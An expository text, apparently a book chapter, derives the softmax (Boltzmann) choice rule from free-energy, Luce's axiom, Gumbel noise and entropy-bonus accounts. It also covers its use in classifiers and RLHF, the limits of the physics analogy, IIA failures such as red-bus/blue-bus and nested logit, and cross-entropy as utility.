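An agent's options have utilities instead of energies, and nobody may know the average utility it will achieve. The formula still follows if the agent maximises the free-energy objective, which is expected utility minus a charge for departing from a reference distribution. Let r(x) be the reference probability of option x, U(x) its utility and β a positive number. A policy p then has the value

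F(p) = Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/r(x)),

where the second sum is the KL divergence of p from r. The best policy is

p\*(x) = r(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ r(x) exp(βU(x)).

To prove this, take the logarithm of p\* and solve for the utility:

U(x) = (1/β) [log(p\*(x)/r(x)) + log Z].

Substituting this into F(p) cancels the reference distribution and leaves

F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p from p\*).

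The divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so the objective's maximum is (1/β) log Z. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by its divergence from p\* divided by β. Physicists minimise the negative of this objective, and the minimum, −kT log Z in Styer's notation, is the free energy.

If the reference distribution is uniform over n options, the divergence from it is log n minus the entropy of p. The agent then maximises expected utility plus 1/β times entropy, and the reference probabilities cancel from p\*, leaving the softmax function:

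p\*(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU).

Suppose options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The table compares four policies under a uniform reference distribution. The middle two are the softmax policies for β = 1 and β = 3.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected utility | KL divergence from uniform | F at β = 1 | F at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
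| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 | 1.486 |
| 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 1.948 | 0.892 | 1.056 | 1.651 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.000 | 1.099 | 0.901 | 1.634 |

For each β, the softmax policy with that β has the highest value. As β approaches zero, the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so the best policy approaches the reference distribution and its value approaches the reference's expected utility, here 1. As β grows without limit, the penalty disappears, the probability of A approaches 1, and the value approaches 2, the highest utility. In this limit, options that tie for the highest utility share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

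A non-uniform reference can outweigh utility over a wide range of β. If it gives A a probability of 0.02 and B and C 0.49 each, the best policy chooses A only 7.5 per cent of the time at β = 1, and at β = 3 it chooses A 44 per cent of the time and B 53 per cent. If the reference probability of A were zero, the agent would not choose A at any finite β. Gans's formula is the case where U is the reward, r is the original language model and 1/β is the KL coefficient.

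*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) interprets the KL penalty as the effort of finding a good option. A person investing savings, for example, has to weigh a better return against the time spent comparing banks. The paper connects this effort to physics through a gas in a box. Compressing a one-particle gas to half its volume at constant temperature takes at least kT log 2 of work. The particle's position was uniform over the whole box and is now uniform over half of it. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is log 2, so the minimum work is kT times the divergence.

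That calculation is correct for the gas, but it doesn't show that the resources an agent uses to search follow the same formula. A real computer uses far more energy than this minimum, and the time needed to compare banks depends on the method used. The derivation of p\* is valid whatever the reason for the penalty, including a designer's wish to keep a system close to its earlier behaviour.

Unlike expected utility, the free-energy objective can rank a mixture of two options above both of them. At β = 1 with a uniform reference distribution, always choosing A has a value of 0.901, always choosing B has a value of −0.099, and tossing a fair coin between them has a value of 1.095. The Independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules this out, because it implies that mixing an option with a worse one can never improve it. An agent that maximises the free-energy objective therefore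 violates Independence when it ranks its own policies, even though its utilities may come from a preference over outcomes that satisfies every axiom. Describing its behaviour requires β and the reference distribution as well as the utilities.

### How softmax entered classification

Neural networks in the 1980s often had one output for each class, and engineers trained them with squared error. A common design used the logistic function to keep each output between 0 and 1. But the outputs for three classes could be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which don't sum to 1 and so can't be the probabilities of mutually exclusive classes.

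In about 1990, John Bridle, who worked on speech recognition at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, proposed a way to turn a network's scores into probabilities. His paper *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting outputs are positive, sum to one and have the same order as the scores. Bridle named the function softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the largest score. He also replaced squared error with log loss, which he justified by imagining that the network picks a class at random according to its probabilities. Minimising the total log loss then maximises the chance that it picks the correct class for every training example.

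Softmax and log loss work well together because their combined gradient is simple. Call the scores z, the logits, and let c be the correct class. The log loss is

−log qᶜ = −zᶜ + log Σ exp(zⱼ).

The slope of the second term with respect to any logit zⱼ is exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum, which is the predicted probability qⱼ. The first term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. So

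slope with respect to zⱼ = qⱼ − yⱼ,

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. This is the predicted probability minus the actual result.

Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the second class is correct. The slopes of the loss with respect to the logits are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. With a learning rate of 1, subtracting these slopes directly from the logits gives 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090. The probability of the correct class rises to 0.551, and the loss falls from 1.408 to 0.596. In a real network, training uses these slopes to calculate changes to the weights that produce the logits. If many examples have the same input, their slopes average to zero when each predicted probability equals the share of examples in that class.

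Squared error lacks this simplicity, and it produces a small gradient when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001. With log loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit has a size of 0.999. With squared error on the same probability, the size is about 0.002, so the network learns very slowly from the mistake.

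Using the number of mistakes as the loss would be even worse, because that loss is flat almost everywhere, as the clinic's was. *Deep learning*, a chapter of Cambridge lecture notes, jokes that people who care only about accuracy pluck softmax with log loss "out of thin air" as a substitute. The chapter justifies this choice on the grounds that the network should be a probability model, and minimising log loss finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

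Logits correspond to −βE, the negative energy multiplied by β. In one of Bridle's classifiers, for example, each class has a centre, and its logit is minus the squared distance from the input to that centre, so the squared distance acts as the energy. On a ten-class problem from speech data, placing each centre at the average of its class gave 68 per cent correct on new examples. Adjusting the centres by training raised this to 78 per cent. Both versions use the same exponential form for the probabilities, so the improvement came from the training method and is little evidence about whether that form was right.

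### How far the physical analogy goes

Machine learning researchers adopted the vocabulary of physics along with the formula. *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* writes the softmax denominator as Z, and Bridle notes that log loss is the basis of learning in the Boltzmann machine, a neural network from 1985. The table compares the physical system with an ordinary classifier and with an agent that chooses by softmax.

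| | System in a heat bath | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | A measurable property of each state | Minus the logit | Minus the utility |
| Temperature | A property of the bath; bodies in contact come to share it | Usually 1, with any other value absorbed into the logits | 1/β, which the designer sets |
| Equilibrium | The result of long exchange of energy | None; the network calculates the probabilities directly | None is necessary |
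| Conservation | Total energy is constant | None | None |
| Heat bath | The surroundings, whose arrangements produce the exponential | None | None |

Energy has the clearest counterpart, the logit, but the two correspond only in the formula. A physicist can measure the energies and the temperature separately, use them to predict the probabilities, and test the prediction. Logits have no such independent measurement. Any set of positive probabilities can be written as a softmax by setting each logit to the logarithm of its probability, so we learn nothing about a classifier by finding that its outputs follow a Boltzmann distribution. For an agent, the softmax form is testable only if something else restricts the utilities, such as a requirement that they stay the same when the list of options changes.

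In a softmax classifier, no physical temperature sets the scale of the energies, though someone can choose a number to play that role. For example, an engineer can divide a trained network's logits by 2 and call 2 the temperature, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order. Unlike the temperatures of two metal blocks in contact, the temperatures of two classifiers don't equalize when the classifiers run side by side.

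A classifier calculates its probabilities in a single pass, so it has no equilibrium to reach. The units of a Boltzmann machine, by contrast, switch on and off at random until the frequencies of their joint states settle. Training an ordinary network also brings its weights near a resting point, but applying a Boltzmann distribution to weights is a separate use of the formula.

Nothing in a classifier corresponds to conservation of energy. Raising one logit leaves the others unchanged, and it lowers their probabilities only because probabilities sum to one. The slopes in the earlier example sum to zero, so moving the logits directly keeps their total at 3. This fixed total doesn't affect the predictions, because adding the same constant to all three logits changes the total but not the probabilities.

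The most important difference is that an agent has no heat bath, since counting the bath's arrangements explains the exponential in physics. An agent's reference distribution corresponds more closely to the number of states at each energy than to a bath. Fitzpatrick shows that the probability of a physical system having roughly a given energy is proportional to the number of its states near that energy, multiplied by exp(−βE). The reference distribution gives the probability of each option before utility has any effect, and it can't explain why utility should enter through an exponential.

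Jaynes explains that maximum entropy gives reliable predictions only for quantities with sharply peaked distributions, and that statistical mechanics succeeds because the number of possible states is enormous. A typical peak has a relative width of about 10⁻¹². A classifier with three classes has no such peak, so the formula's success for gases is no evidence that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and they have to be checked against observed outcomes.

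### Adding a constant and changing the scale

Unlike preferences in expected-utility theory, softmax probabilities depend on the scale of the utility function when β is fixed. Adding a constant c to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies each exponential and the denominator by exp(βc). For example, utilities of 102, 101 and 100 give the same policy as 2, 1 and 0.

Multiplying the utilities by a positive number changes the probabilities. At β = 1, utilities of 6, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, the same as utilities of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 3. An agent that maximised expected utility would make the same choices with either set of utilities.

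The difference can be very large. For a correct result, spam in the inbox and a lost letter, the mailbox owner had utilities of 1, 0.95 and 0, or equivalently losses of 0, 1 and 20. Suppose an agent picks one of these outcomes directly for each message, using softmax with a uniform reference and β = 1. It would lose a letter 16 per cent of the time using the utilities, but only about 1.5 times in a billion using the negatives of the losses. Raising β to 20 for the utilities would make the two agents identical, because only the product of β and the differences in utility affects the probabilities.

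## Softmax as a rule for choosing actions

An agent that chooses by softmax with β = 1 among options with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 takes the worst one 9 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that maximised expected utility would never take it. The softmax agent's preferences depend on the source of its randomness, and psychologists and economists have derived the same formula from three different accounts of that source.

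### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition on choice probabilities that doesn't mention utility at all. Suppose a café customer orders coffee 50 per cent of the time, tea 30 per cent and milk 20 per cent. If the café runs out of milk, Luce's axiom requires the odds of coffee against tea to stay at 5 to 3, so the customer orders coffee 62.5 per cent of the time and tea 37.5 per cent. Economists know the condition as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For any two menus A and B that both contain x and y,

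P(x from A) / P(y from A) = P(x from B) / P(y from B).

If every probability is positive, IIA implies that each option has a fixed weight. In the drinks example, each drink's weight can be its odds against milk: 2.5 for coffee, 1.5 for tea and 1 for milk. These odds are the same in every menu, so the probability of a drink is its weight divided by the total weight of the drinks on offer. The logarithms of the weights, 0.92, 0.41 and 0, serve as logits. Anyone whose choices satisfy IIA therefore chooses by softmax for some assignment of utilities.

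Those utilities come from the choices themselves. Utilities measured in another way, such as through gambles, might enter the probabilities through some other function. To rule this out we need a stronger condition, that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities. Let ψ(d) be the odds of an option against one that is worse by d. If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, the odds of a against c are the product of the other two odds:

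ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β positive. For example, if one unit of utility doubles the odds, two units must quadruple them. The argument needs at least three options, because two options form only one pair, so there are no other odds to multiply by.

The axiom is hard to test in full. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's own characterisation requires data from every possible menu, which most experiments and surveys can't collect. With 20 options, there are more than a million menus. According to *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015), menus of two and three options are enough, which reduces the number to 1,330.

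### Utility plus Gumbel noise

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that people always pick the option that looks best to them, but that how good an option looks varies from moment to moment. Each option has a fixed utility plus some random noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model, and Daniel McFadden developed its use in economics in the 1970s.

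Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, but softmax follows from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. This noise is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). If wᵢ = exp(βuᵢ), where uᵢ is the utility of option i, then the option's utility plus its noise is at most x with probability exp(−wᵢ exp(−βx)).

Now replace each total x by t = exp(−βx), so that the highest total becomes the smallest t. The chance that option i's t exceeds a given value is exp(−wᵢt), which is the formula for a random waiting time with rate wᵢ. The choice has become a race, and the option that arrives first wins. Option i wins at time t if it arrives then and all the others arrive later, so we multiply its density by the others' chances of being late and add up over all times:

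P(i) = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of wᵢ exp(−(w₁ + … + wₙ)t) dt = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley and asks whether any other noise would produce it. He assumes that the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. If people only choose between two options, some other distributions give exactly the same probabilities as the Gumbel, and Thurstone's normal noise gives nearly the same. If the experiment also includes choices among three options, only the Gumbel agrees with Luce's axiom.

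Yellott also gives a reason for accepting Gumbel noise that doesn't begin with IIA. Suppose someone may take one drink from a tray holding a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the tray instead held five identical copies of each, the chance of their choosing coffee should presumably be the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel model guarantees this for every number of copies. On its own, this requirement is weaker than IIA, but combined with Thurstone's kind of noise it implies IIA.

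Other random rules can violate IIA without being obviously unreasonable. In Thompson sampling, an agent that is unsure what its options are worth draws a possible value for each one from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives an example in which option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and option b is worth 0 or 4. With only a and b available, a wins in three of the four equally likely cases, so the odds of choosing a over b are 3 to 1. Adding an option c that is certainly worth 3 lowers those odds to 2 to 1, because c now wins the case where a is worth 2 and b is worth 0.

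| Value of a | Value of b | Winner from a and b | Winner from a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | a | c |
| 2 | 4 | b | b |
| 5 | 0 | a | a |
| 5 | 4 | a | a |

Adding c lowers the odds of a against b to 2 to 1, although the agent's beliefs about a and b haven't changed. Option c wins only when a and b are both low. Without c, a would have won in those cases, so c takes its whole share from a. IIA fails here because the agent's uncertainty isn't distributed like Gumbel noise, and it is hard to see that as a mistake.

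### Utility plus an entropy bonus

An agent may also randomise on purpose. By the variational principle, softmax maximises expected utility plus 1/β times entropy. Fudenberg and colleagues study a wider family of agents, each of which chooses its probabilities p to maximise

Σ [p(x)u(x) − c(p(x))],

where c is a convex cost that depends only on an option's probability. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so u(x) − c′(p(x)) has the same value for every option. If c(p) = (1/β) p log p, then c′(p) = (1/β)(log p + 1), and so

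log p(x) = βu(x) + a constant,

which is softmax.

Different costs lead to different rules. The economist John Harsanyi used a cost proportional to −log p. The table compares the odds of choosing the best option over any one of the others under the two costs, when the best option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.

| Number of options worth 0 | Odds with c(p) = p log p | Odds with c(p) = −log p |
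|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 1.10 |

With Harsanyi's cost, the agent discriminates less between options as the menu grows. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, if the set of choices is rich enough, the entropy cost is the only member of the family that satisfies IIA, up to terms that don't affect behaviour.

One explanation for this objective is that carrying out a choice accurately takes effort. Fudenberg and colleagues offer another, in which the agent doesn't know its own utilities and guards against the worst case. In their account, an imagined opponent sees the agent's probabilities and then adjusts the utility of each option, trying to lower the agent's average utility while facing a penalty for low adjustments. The opponent leaves higher adjustments on options the agent rarely picks, because these have little effect on the average. With a suitable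 penalty, the adjustment to option x is −(1/β) log p(x), and its average is the entropy bonus.

Some people seem to randomise deliberately. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which subjects were asked the same question about lotteries several times in a row. Most gave different answers, even though they knew the question would be repeated, and 29 per cent of subjects paid to have a coin decide. This happened mostly on questions with no clearly better answer, and subjects typically explained that they didn't know which option was best. These findings support deliberate randomising, but they don't favour entropy over other possible cost functions.

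### One set of probabilities, several preferences

For the earlier options worth 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1, the softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 under every account, but the agent's preferences differ from one account to another.

If the noise is a real change in taste, the agent always gets what it wants most at that moment. With the noise centred on zero, the average value it gets is log(e² + e + 1), or 2.41. If the noise is an error of perception, the agent wants the option worth 2 but sometimes chooses another, and the menu is worth only its expected utility, 1.58. If the agent has an entropy bonus, it prefers the mixture to any single option, and the menu is again worth 2.41, of which 1.58 is expected utility and 0.83 is entropy. Luce's axiom does not determine the value of the menu.

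An observer can't tell which account is right by watching the agent choose from menus. Fudenberg and colleagues note that one can't even tell from such data whether the agent prefers a larger menu or a smaller one. To find out, the observer would need to see the agent choose between menus, for instance by paying to keep an option available.

### The conflict with expected utility

With the entropy bonus, the value of a menu is (1/β) log Σ exp(βu), often called its soft value. At β = 1, a menu of two options each worth 0 has a soft value of log 2, about 0.69. This violates the Independence axiom. Under that axiom, a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either, so the menu should be worth 0.

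The discrepancy grows over a series of decisions. If the agent doesn't discount the future, ten choices between pairs of worthless options have a combined soft value of 6.93, so it would turn down a certain gain of 6 to make them.

Dropping the bonus while keeping the softmax probabilities creates another problem. A menu whose only option is worth 1 has a value of 1. If an option worth 0 is added, the agent takes it 27 per cent of the time, so the expected utility of the menu falls to 0.73. An agent that valued menus this way would prefer to have inferior options removed. Measuring entropy relative to the uniform distribution, as in the free-energy objective with a uniform reference, also makes the larger menu worth less than 1, because it subtracts log 2 from the soft value of 1.31 and leaves 0.62.

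### Separating chance from choice

Pitis tries to keep both the entropy bonus and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by limiting what the axioms apply to.

Pitis distinguishes between chance and choice. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to plans in which the agent never randomises, so that all the uncertainty comes from the environment, and to lotteries in which nature picks one such plan in advance. If nature tosses a coin between two options worth 0, the result is worth 0, but if the agent chooses between them itself, the axioms don't determine the value, even when its probabilities match the coin's. Pitis treats the two cases differently because an agent that makes its own choice can still change its mind, for example after learning something new.

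Two further assumptions connect decisions over time. First, the agent ranks plans that share a first action by the expected value of what follows. Second, it averages over the environment's randomness in the usual way when it must choose again in the next situation. Pitis adds the second assumption separately because the axioms cover only plans without randomisation.

Policy IIA is the stronger form of Luce's condition, under which the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. Policy monotonicity means that a better action always has a higher probability than a worse one. By the argument about ψ, an agent that meets both conditions chooses by softmax, but the conditions don't determine the value of a menu.

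Value IIA requires that the probability of an action depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Removing an action that the agent picks a quarter of the time must therefore lower the menu's value by the same amount whether the menu holds four equal actions or one strong action and one weak one. Value monotonicity means that improving an action never makes the menu worse.

Pitis's theorem is that an agent with at least three actions, and a discount factor below 1, satisfies all these conditions if and only if, for some positive β, it chooses by softmax and values menus by the soft value. To see where the logarithm comes from, let f(p) be the value lost by removing an action with probability p. In a menu of two actions worth q₁ and q₂, removing either one leaves the value of the other, so the menu is worth both q₁ + f(p₂) and q₂ + f(p₁). Softmax gives q₁ − q₂ in terms of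 the probabilities, and therefore

f(p) − f(1 − p) = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

With three actions, we can build the menu by adding them one at a time, and the total must not depend on the order. Only one function satisfies both requirements:

f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

The proof that there is no other solution uses the difference h between f and this formula. The equation for two actions implies that h(p) = h(1 − p), and h(0) is 0. If h had a positive maximum at some p, the equation for three actions would imply that h has the same value at p(1 − p), then at a smaller point found in the same way, and so on towards 0, where h is 0. A negative minimum leads to the same contradiction, so h is 0 everywhere.

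For utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the total does not depend on the order in which the actions are added. Starting with the best action gives 2. The second action has a probability of 0.269 when only the first two are available, and it adds 0.313. The third has a probability of 0.090 among all three and adds 0.094, for a total of 2.41. Starting with the worst action gives 0. The middle action then adds 1.313 and the best adds 1.094, which also gives 2.41.

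### How much the theorem justifies

Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. Either of two other conditions could replace it. One is that a tiny improvement to an action raises the menu's value by that improvement times the action's probability. The other is Fudenberg and colleagues' additive form. Given the remaining premises, all three are equivalent, so a reason to doubt one applies equally to the others.

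Policy monotonicity also excludes the ordinary expected-utility maximiser, because an agent that always takes the best action gives the second-best and third-best the same probability, zero. Since the theorem assumes policy monotonicity, it can't show that softmax is better than maximising. Pitis accepts this, and describes the choice between them as a design decision that depends on whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

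The theorem also needs at least three actions. With only two, many increasing functions of the difference in value satisfy Policy IIA. This matters for language models because people who judge their outputs often compare only two at a time.

Pitis assumes that choice is valuable without explaining why. The usual reasons for randomising, such as exploring or coping with hidden information, don't determine the softmax form, the entropy bonus or β. If two options are both certainly worth 0 and there is nothing to learn, the ability to change one's mind has no use, yet the bonus is still 0.69. If there is something to learn, the value of flexibility should depend on how much, but the entropy of a softmax policy depends only on β and the current values. The theorem shows that an entropy bonus is compatible with Independence when Independence covers only chance, but a designer still needs a separate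 reason to want the bonus.

### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

Luce's axiom, Yellott's uniqueness result, the case for the entropy cost and Pitis's theorem all involve independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Pitis regards the agreement between different derivations as evidence that the softmax formula is important, but that agreement gives little support for the formula where IIA is wrong.

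The standard counterexample to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) goes back to an objection by the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the two buses should be equally likely, and IIA keeps the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1. All three options therefore get a probability of one third, which means that adding the blue bus lowers the probability of driving from one half to one third. It is more plausible that the commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses.

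Pitis applies the same idea to a language model choosing among eleven replies of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives each reply a probability of 1/11, so the model sends one of the paraphrases about 91 per cent of the time and the other reply about 9 per cent. The entropy bonus also rewards the agent for having more paraphrases to choose from, as if they gave it more freedom. At β = 1, if every reply is worth 0, the eleven replies have a soft value of 2.40, compared with 0.69 for one paraphrase and the other reply.

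The problem arises because each paraphrase gets its own independent draw of Gumbel noise, so the message they share has ten chances to look best. But whatever makes one paraphrase look good at a given moment probably makes the others look good too. Yellott's example of a tray of drinks avoids this problem only because every drink has the same number of copies.

A reference distribution can remove the distortion, but only if it already accounts for the duplicates. With a KL penalty, the log-odds between two replies are β times the difference in their values, plus their log-odds under the reference. If the original language model gave the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 0.5, their combined probability would still be 0.5 when all the replies have equal value.

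When options are distinct, IIA is useful in practice because an engineer can add or remove actions without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. Pitis suggests checking whether the log-odds between two actions change as other actions are added or removed. They never change for a softmax agent with fixed values, so the check is informative about people or other choice rules. Whether the log-odds should stay the same for a softmax agent depends on whether the designer's list of actions contains near-copies.

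### Nested logit

McFadden's nested logit model, from 1978, puts similar options into groups called nests. The agent first picks a nest and then an option inside it. Within nest k, it uses softmax with its own inverse temperature βₖ. The probability of the nest is proportional to

exp(μVₖ), where Vₖ = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖu),

and the sum runs over the options in the nest. Vₖ is the nest's soft value, and μ is the inverse temperature for choosing between nests. If every βₖ equals μ, the model reduces to ordinary softmax. Making βₖ larger than μ reduces the credit that a nest gets for containing many similar options.

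Of the eleven replies, the ten paraphrases form one nest and the different reply forms another. If every reply has a value of 0, the paraphrase nest has weight 10 to the power μ/βₖ, and the other nest has weight 1. In the table, μ = 1.

| βₖ for the paraphrases | Probability of any paraphrase | Probability of the different reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
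| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IIA still holds inside each nest, so the odds between two paraphrases don't depend on which others are present. It no longer holds across nests, which is the purpose of the model. With the buses in one nest and a very high βₖ, adding the blue bus changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability of choosing the car stays at one half.

The repair requires someone to decide which options are similar. That is easy for two buses but much harder for replies, which may share facts but differ in tone, or share a tone but differ in facts, so no single grouping fits. Pitis describes training language models with nested preferences, or with nests that overlap, as an open direction. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) instead attach the random preference to the attributes of options, not the options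 themselves. They prove that this produces essentially the same set of choice rules as random utility.

### Why choices do not reveal β

None of these derivations gives a value for β. Suppose a customer picks coffee over tea three times out of four. The log-odds, which equal β times the difference in utility, are 1.10. The difference could be 1 with β at 1.10, or 10 with β at 0.11. An observer who sees only these choices can't tell whether the customer has a strong preference and chooses with a lot of noise, or has a weak preference and chooses with less noise.

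More data of the same kind won't separate the scale of the utilities from β. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of choices, any two descriptions of the same behaviour differ only by multiplying the utilities and the cost by the same positive number, apart from terms that have no effect. Multiplying the entropy cost by 10 means dividing β by 10. Choices among gambles don't fix the scale either, because the unit of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is also arbitrary.

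β acquires a definite value only once someone fixes the unit. If utility is simply money in dollars, a person who takes the better of two offers 73 per cent of the time when they differ by a dollar has a β of 1 if utility is counted in dollars and 0.01 if it is counted in cents. The assumption that utility equals money then does the work that the choices couldn't. In RLHF, doubling both the rewards and the KL coefficient leaves the best policy unchanged, so Pitis points out that an engineer who tunes the two separately is searching the same policies more than once.

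Performance does not favor any particular finite value of β either. Pitis proves that the agent's expected return, not counting the entropy bonus, never falls as β rises. In a single decision among n options, the expected utility of softmax is at most (log n)/β below that of the best option. For utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the actual shortfall is 0.425 at β = 1 and 0.052 at β = 3. A designer who cared only about return in a fully known problem would make β as large as possible, so choosing a particular finite value requires another reason, such as the need to explore or to stay near a reference policy.

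## Cross-entropy minimised by predicting and by acting

Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which choices maximise expected utility. We can therefore pick any positive β, turn the utilities into probabilities with the exponential formula, and describe the agent as minimising a loss. This loss is cross-entropy, which is also used to train classifiers, but the agent lowers it by acting to change the outcomes rather than by changing the predicted probabilities.

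The cross-entropy H(p, q) is the average of −log q(x) over draws from p. A learner receives p from the data and adjusts q to reduce this average. An actor starts with a fixed q, which describes the world it wants, and reduces the average by changing the world, which changes p. For example, someone who expects a room to be at 20 degrees and finds it at 15 can remove the mismatch either by changing the expectation to 15 or by heating the room to 20.

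### Expected utility as code length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) describes minimising cross-entropy by acting in terms of codes. An efficient code uses short descriptions for common things. Morse code, for instance, uses one dot for E and four symbols for Q. The best code for a distribution q describes outcome x in −log₂ q(x) bits, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 under q takes 3 bits. If outcomes follow p instead, the average description length is the cross-entropy H(p, q).

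Wentworth deliberately uses a code that doesn't fit the world as it is. For example, the code might give short descriptions to worlds that contain a finished house and long ones to worlds that contain piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

To get such a code from a utility function U on a finite list of outcomes, let the target distribution be the softmax of U,

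q(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives −log q(x) = log Z − βU(x). If action a produces outcomes with distribution pₐ, averaging over them gives

H(pₐ, q) = log Z − β × (expected utility of a).

Since log Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility has the lowest cross-entropy for any positive β. Conversely, any target that gives every outcome a positive probability defines a utility function, U(x) = log q(x).

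An agent that can choose the outcome minimises cross-entropy by always bringing about the best one, rather than by reproducing the target distribution. For utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the target probabilities at β = 1 are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Reproducing them exactly gives a cross-entropy of 0.832, while always bringing about the best outcome gives 0.408, the lowest possible.

### Can the entropy be treated as fixed?

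As before, cross-entropy splits into entropy and KL divergence:

H(pₐ, q) = H(pₐ) + KL(pₐ from q).

Wentworth interprets the two terms as two tasks: making the world more predictable and making it resemble the target. If no action can change the entropy, only the second task remains, and maximising expected utility means making the world as similar to the target as possible. But actions usually differ in how predictable their results are, so he offers a way to rewrite the problem with a fixed entropy.

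Suppose an actor can let either a coin or a die determine the result x. Choosing the coin gives a result with less entropy. Now imagine that the coin and the die are always thrown, and include both throws in the description of the world along with x. The entropy of this larger world is log 2 + log 6 = log 12 whichever one the actor uses, because the two throws determine x. Let the new target give x its old probabilities and treat all 12 combinations of throws as equally likely. The new cross-entropy is the old one plus log 12, and subtracting the entropy gives

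KL for the larger world = H(pₐ, q) + log 12 − log 12 = H(pₐ, q).

The rewriting is valid, but it only expresses the old cross-entropy as a divergence. It also weakens the idea of making the world look like the target. In the new target, x is independent of the throws, while in the world x copies one of them, so the divergence can't reach zero unless the original target gives one outcome probability 1. Dropping the entropy term without enlarging the world in this way can change the decision.

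### An example in which the two orders disagree

Suppose the world has two states, with U(0) = 0.001 and U(1) = 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B does so with probability 0.5. At β = 1, the target probability of state 0 is 0.50025. The table compares four ways to score the actions, with losses in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Score | Action A | Action B | Better action |
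|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.00099 | 0.00050 | A |
| Cross-entropy, world first: H(pₐ, q) | 0.69266 | 0.69315 | A |
| KL divergence of the world from the target | 0.637 | 0.000 | B |
| Cross-entropy, target first: H(q, pₐ) | 2.306 | 0.693 | B |

With the world first, cross-entropy agrees with expected utility, as the derivation requires. The margin is tiny because the utilities are nearly equal.

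The KL divergence is lower for B because it equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the outcome. Minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility plus 1/β times that entropy. B has 0.637 nats more entropy than A, while A has only 0.00049 more expected utility. A therefore has the lower divergence only when β is above about 1,300 (0.637 / 0.00049).

This entropy bonus also covers chance in the environment, whereas the one in Pitis's theorem applied only to an agent's own randomising. An agent that minimised the KL divergence would give up something of value to have a coin toss decide between two worthless outcomes, so it would violate Independence even for ordinary lotteries.

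With the target first, cross-entropy treats the action's results as a forecast and scores that forecast on samples from the target. A has a high loss because it makes state 1 rare, while the target gives that state a probability of almost one half. An action that guaranteed state 0 would have the highest expected utility, yet its loss would be infinite at every finite β, because it gives zero probability to a state that is possible under the target. This order suits a learner, whose model should give some probability to everything that may occur, but it would penalise an actor for preventing a disaster completely.

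A designer may still want to match a target distribution. If the target gives outcome 0 a probability of 70 per cent, an action that always produces outcome 0 has a cross-entropy of 0.357, and one that produces it 70 per cent of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.611. The KL divergence ranks them the other way, at 0.357 and 0 respectively. Someone who wants a text generator to give varied replies in set proportions should use the divergence, since minimising cross-entropy with the generator's distribution as the first argument leads to a single best reply (an extreme form of mode collapse).

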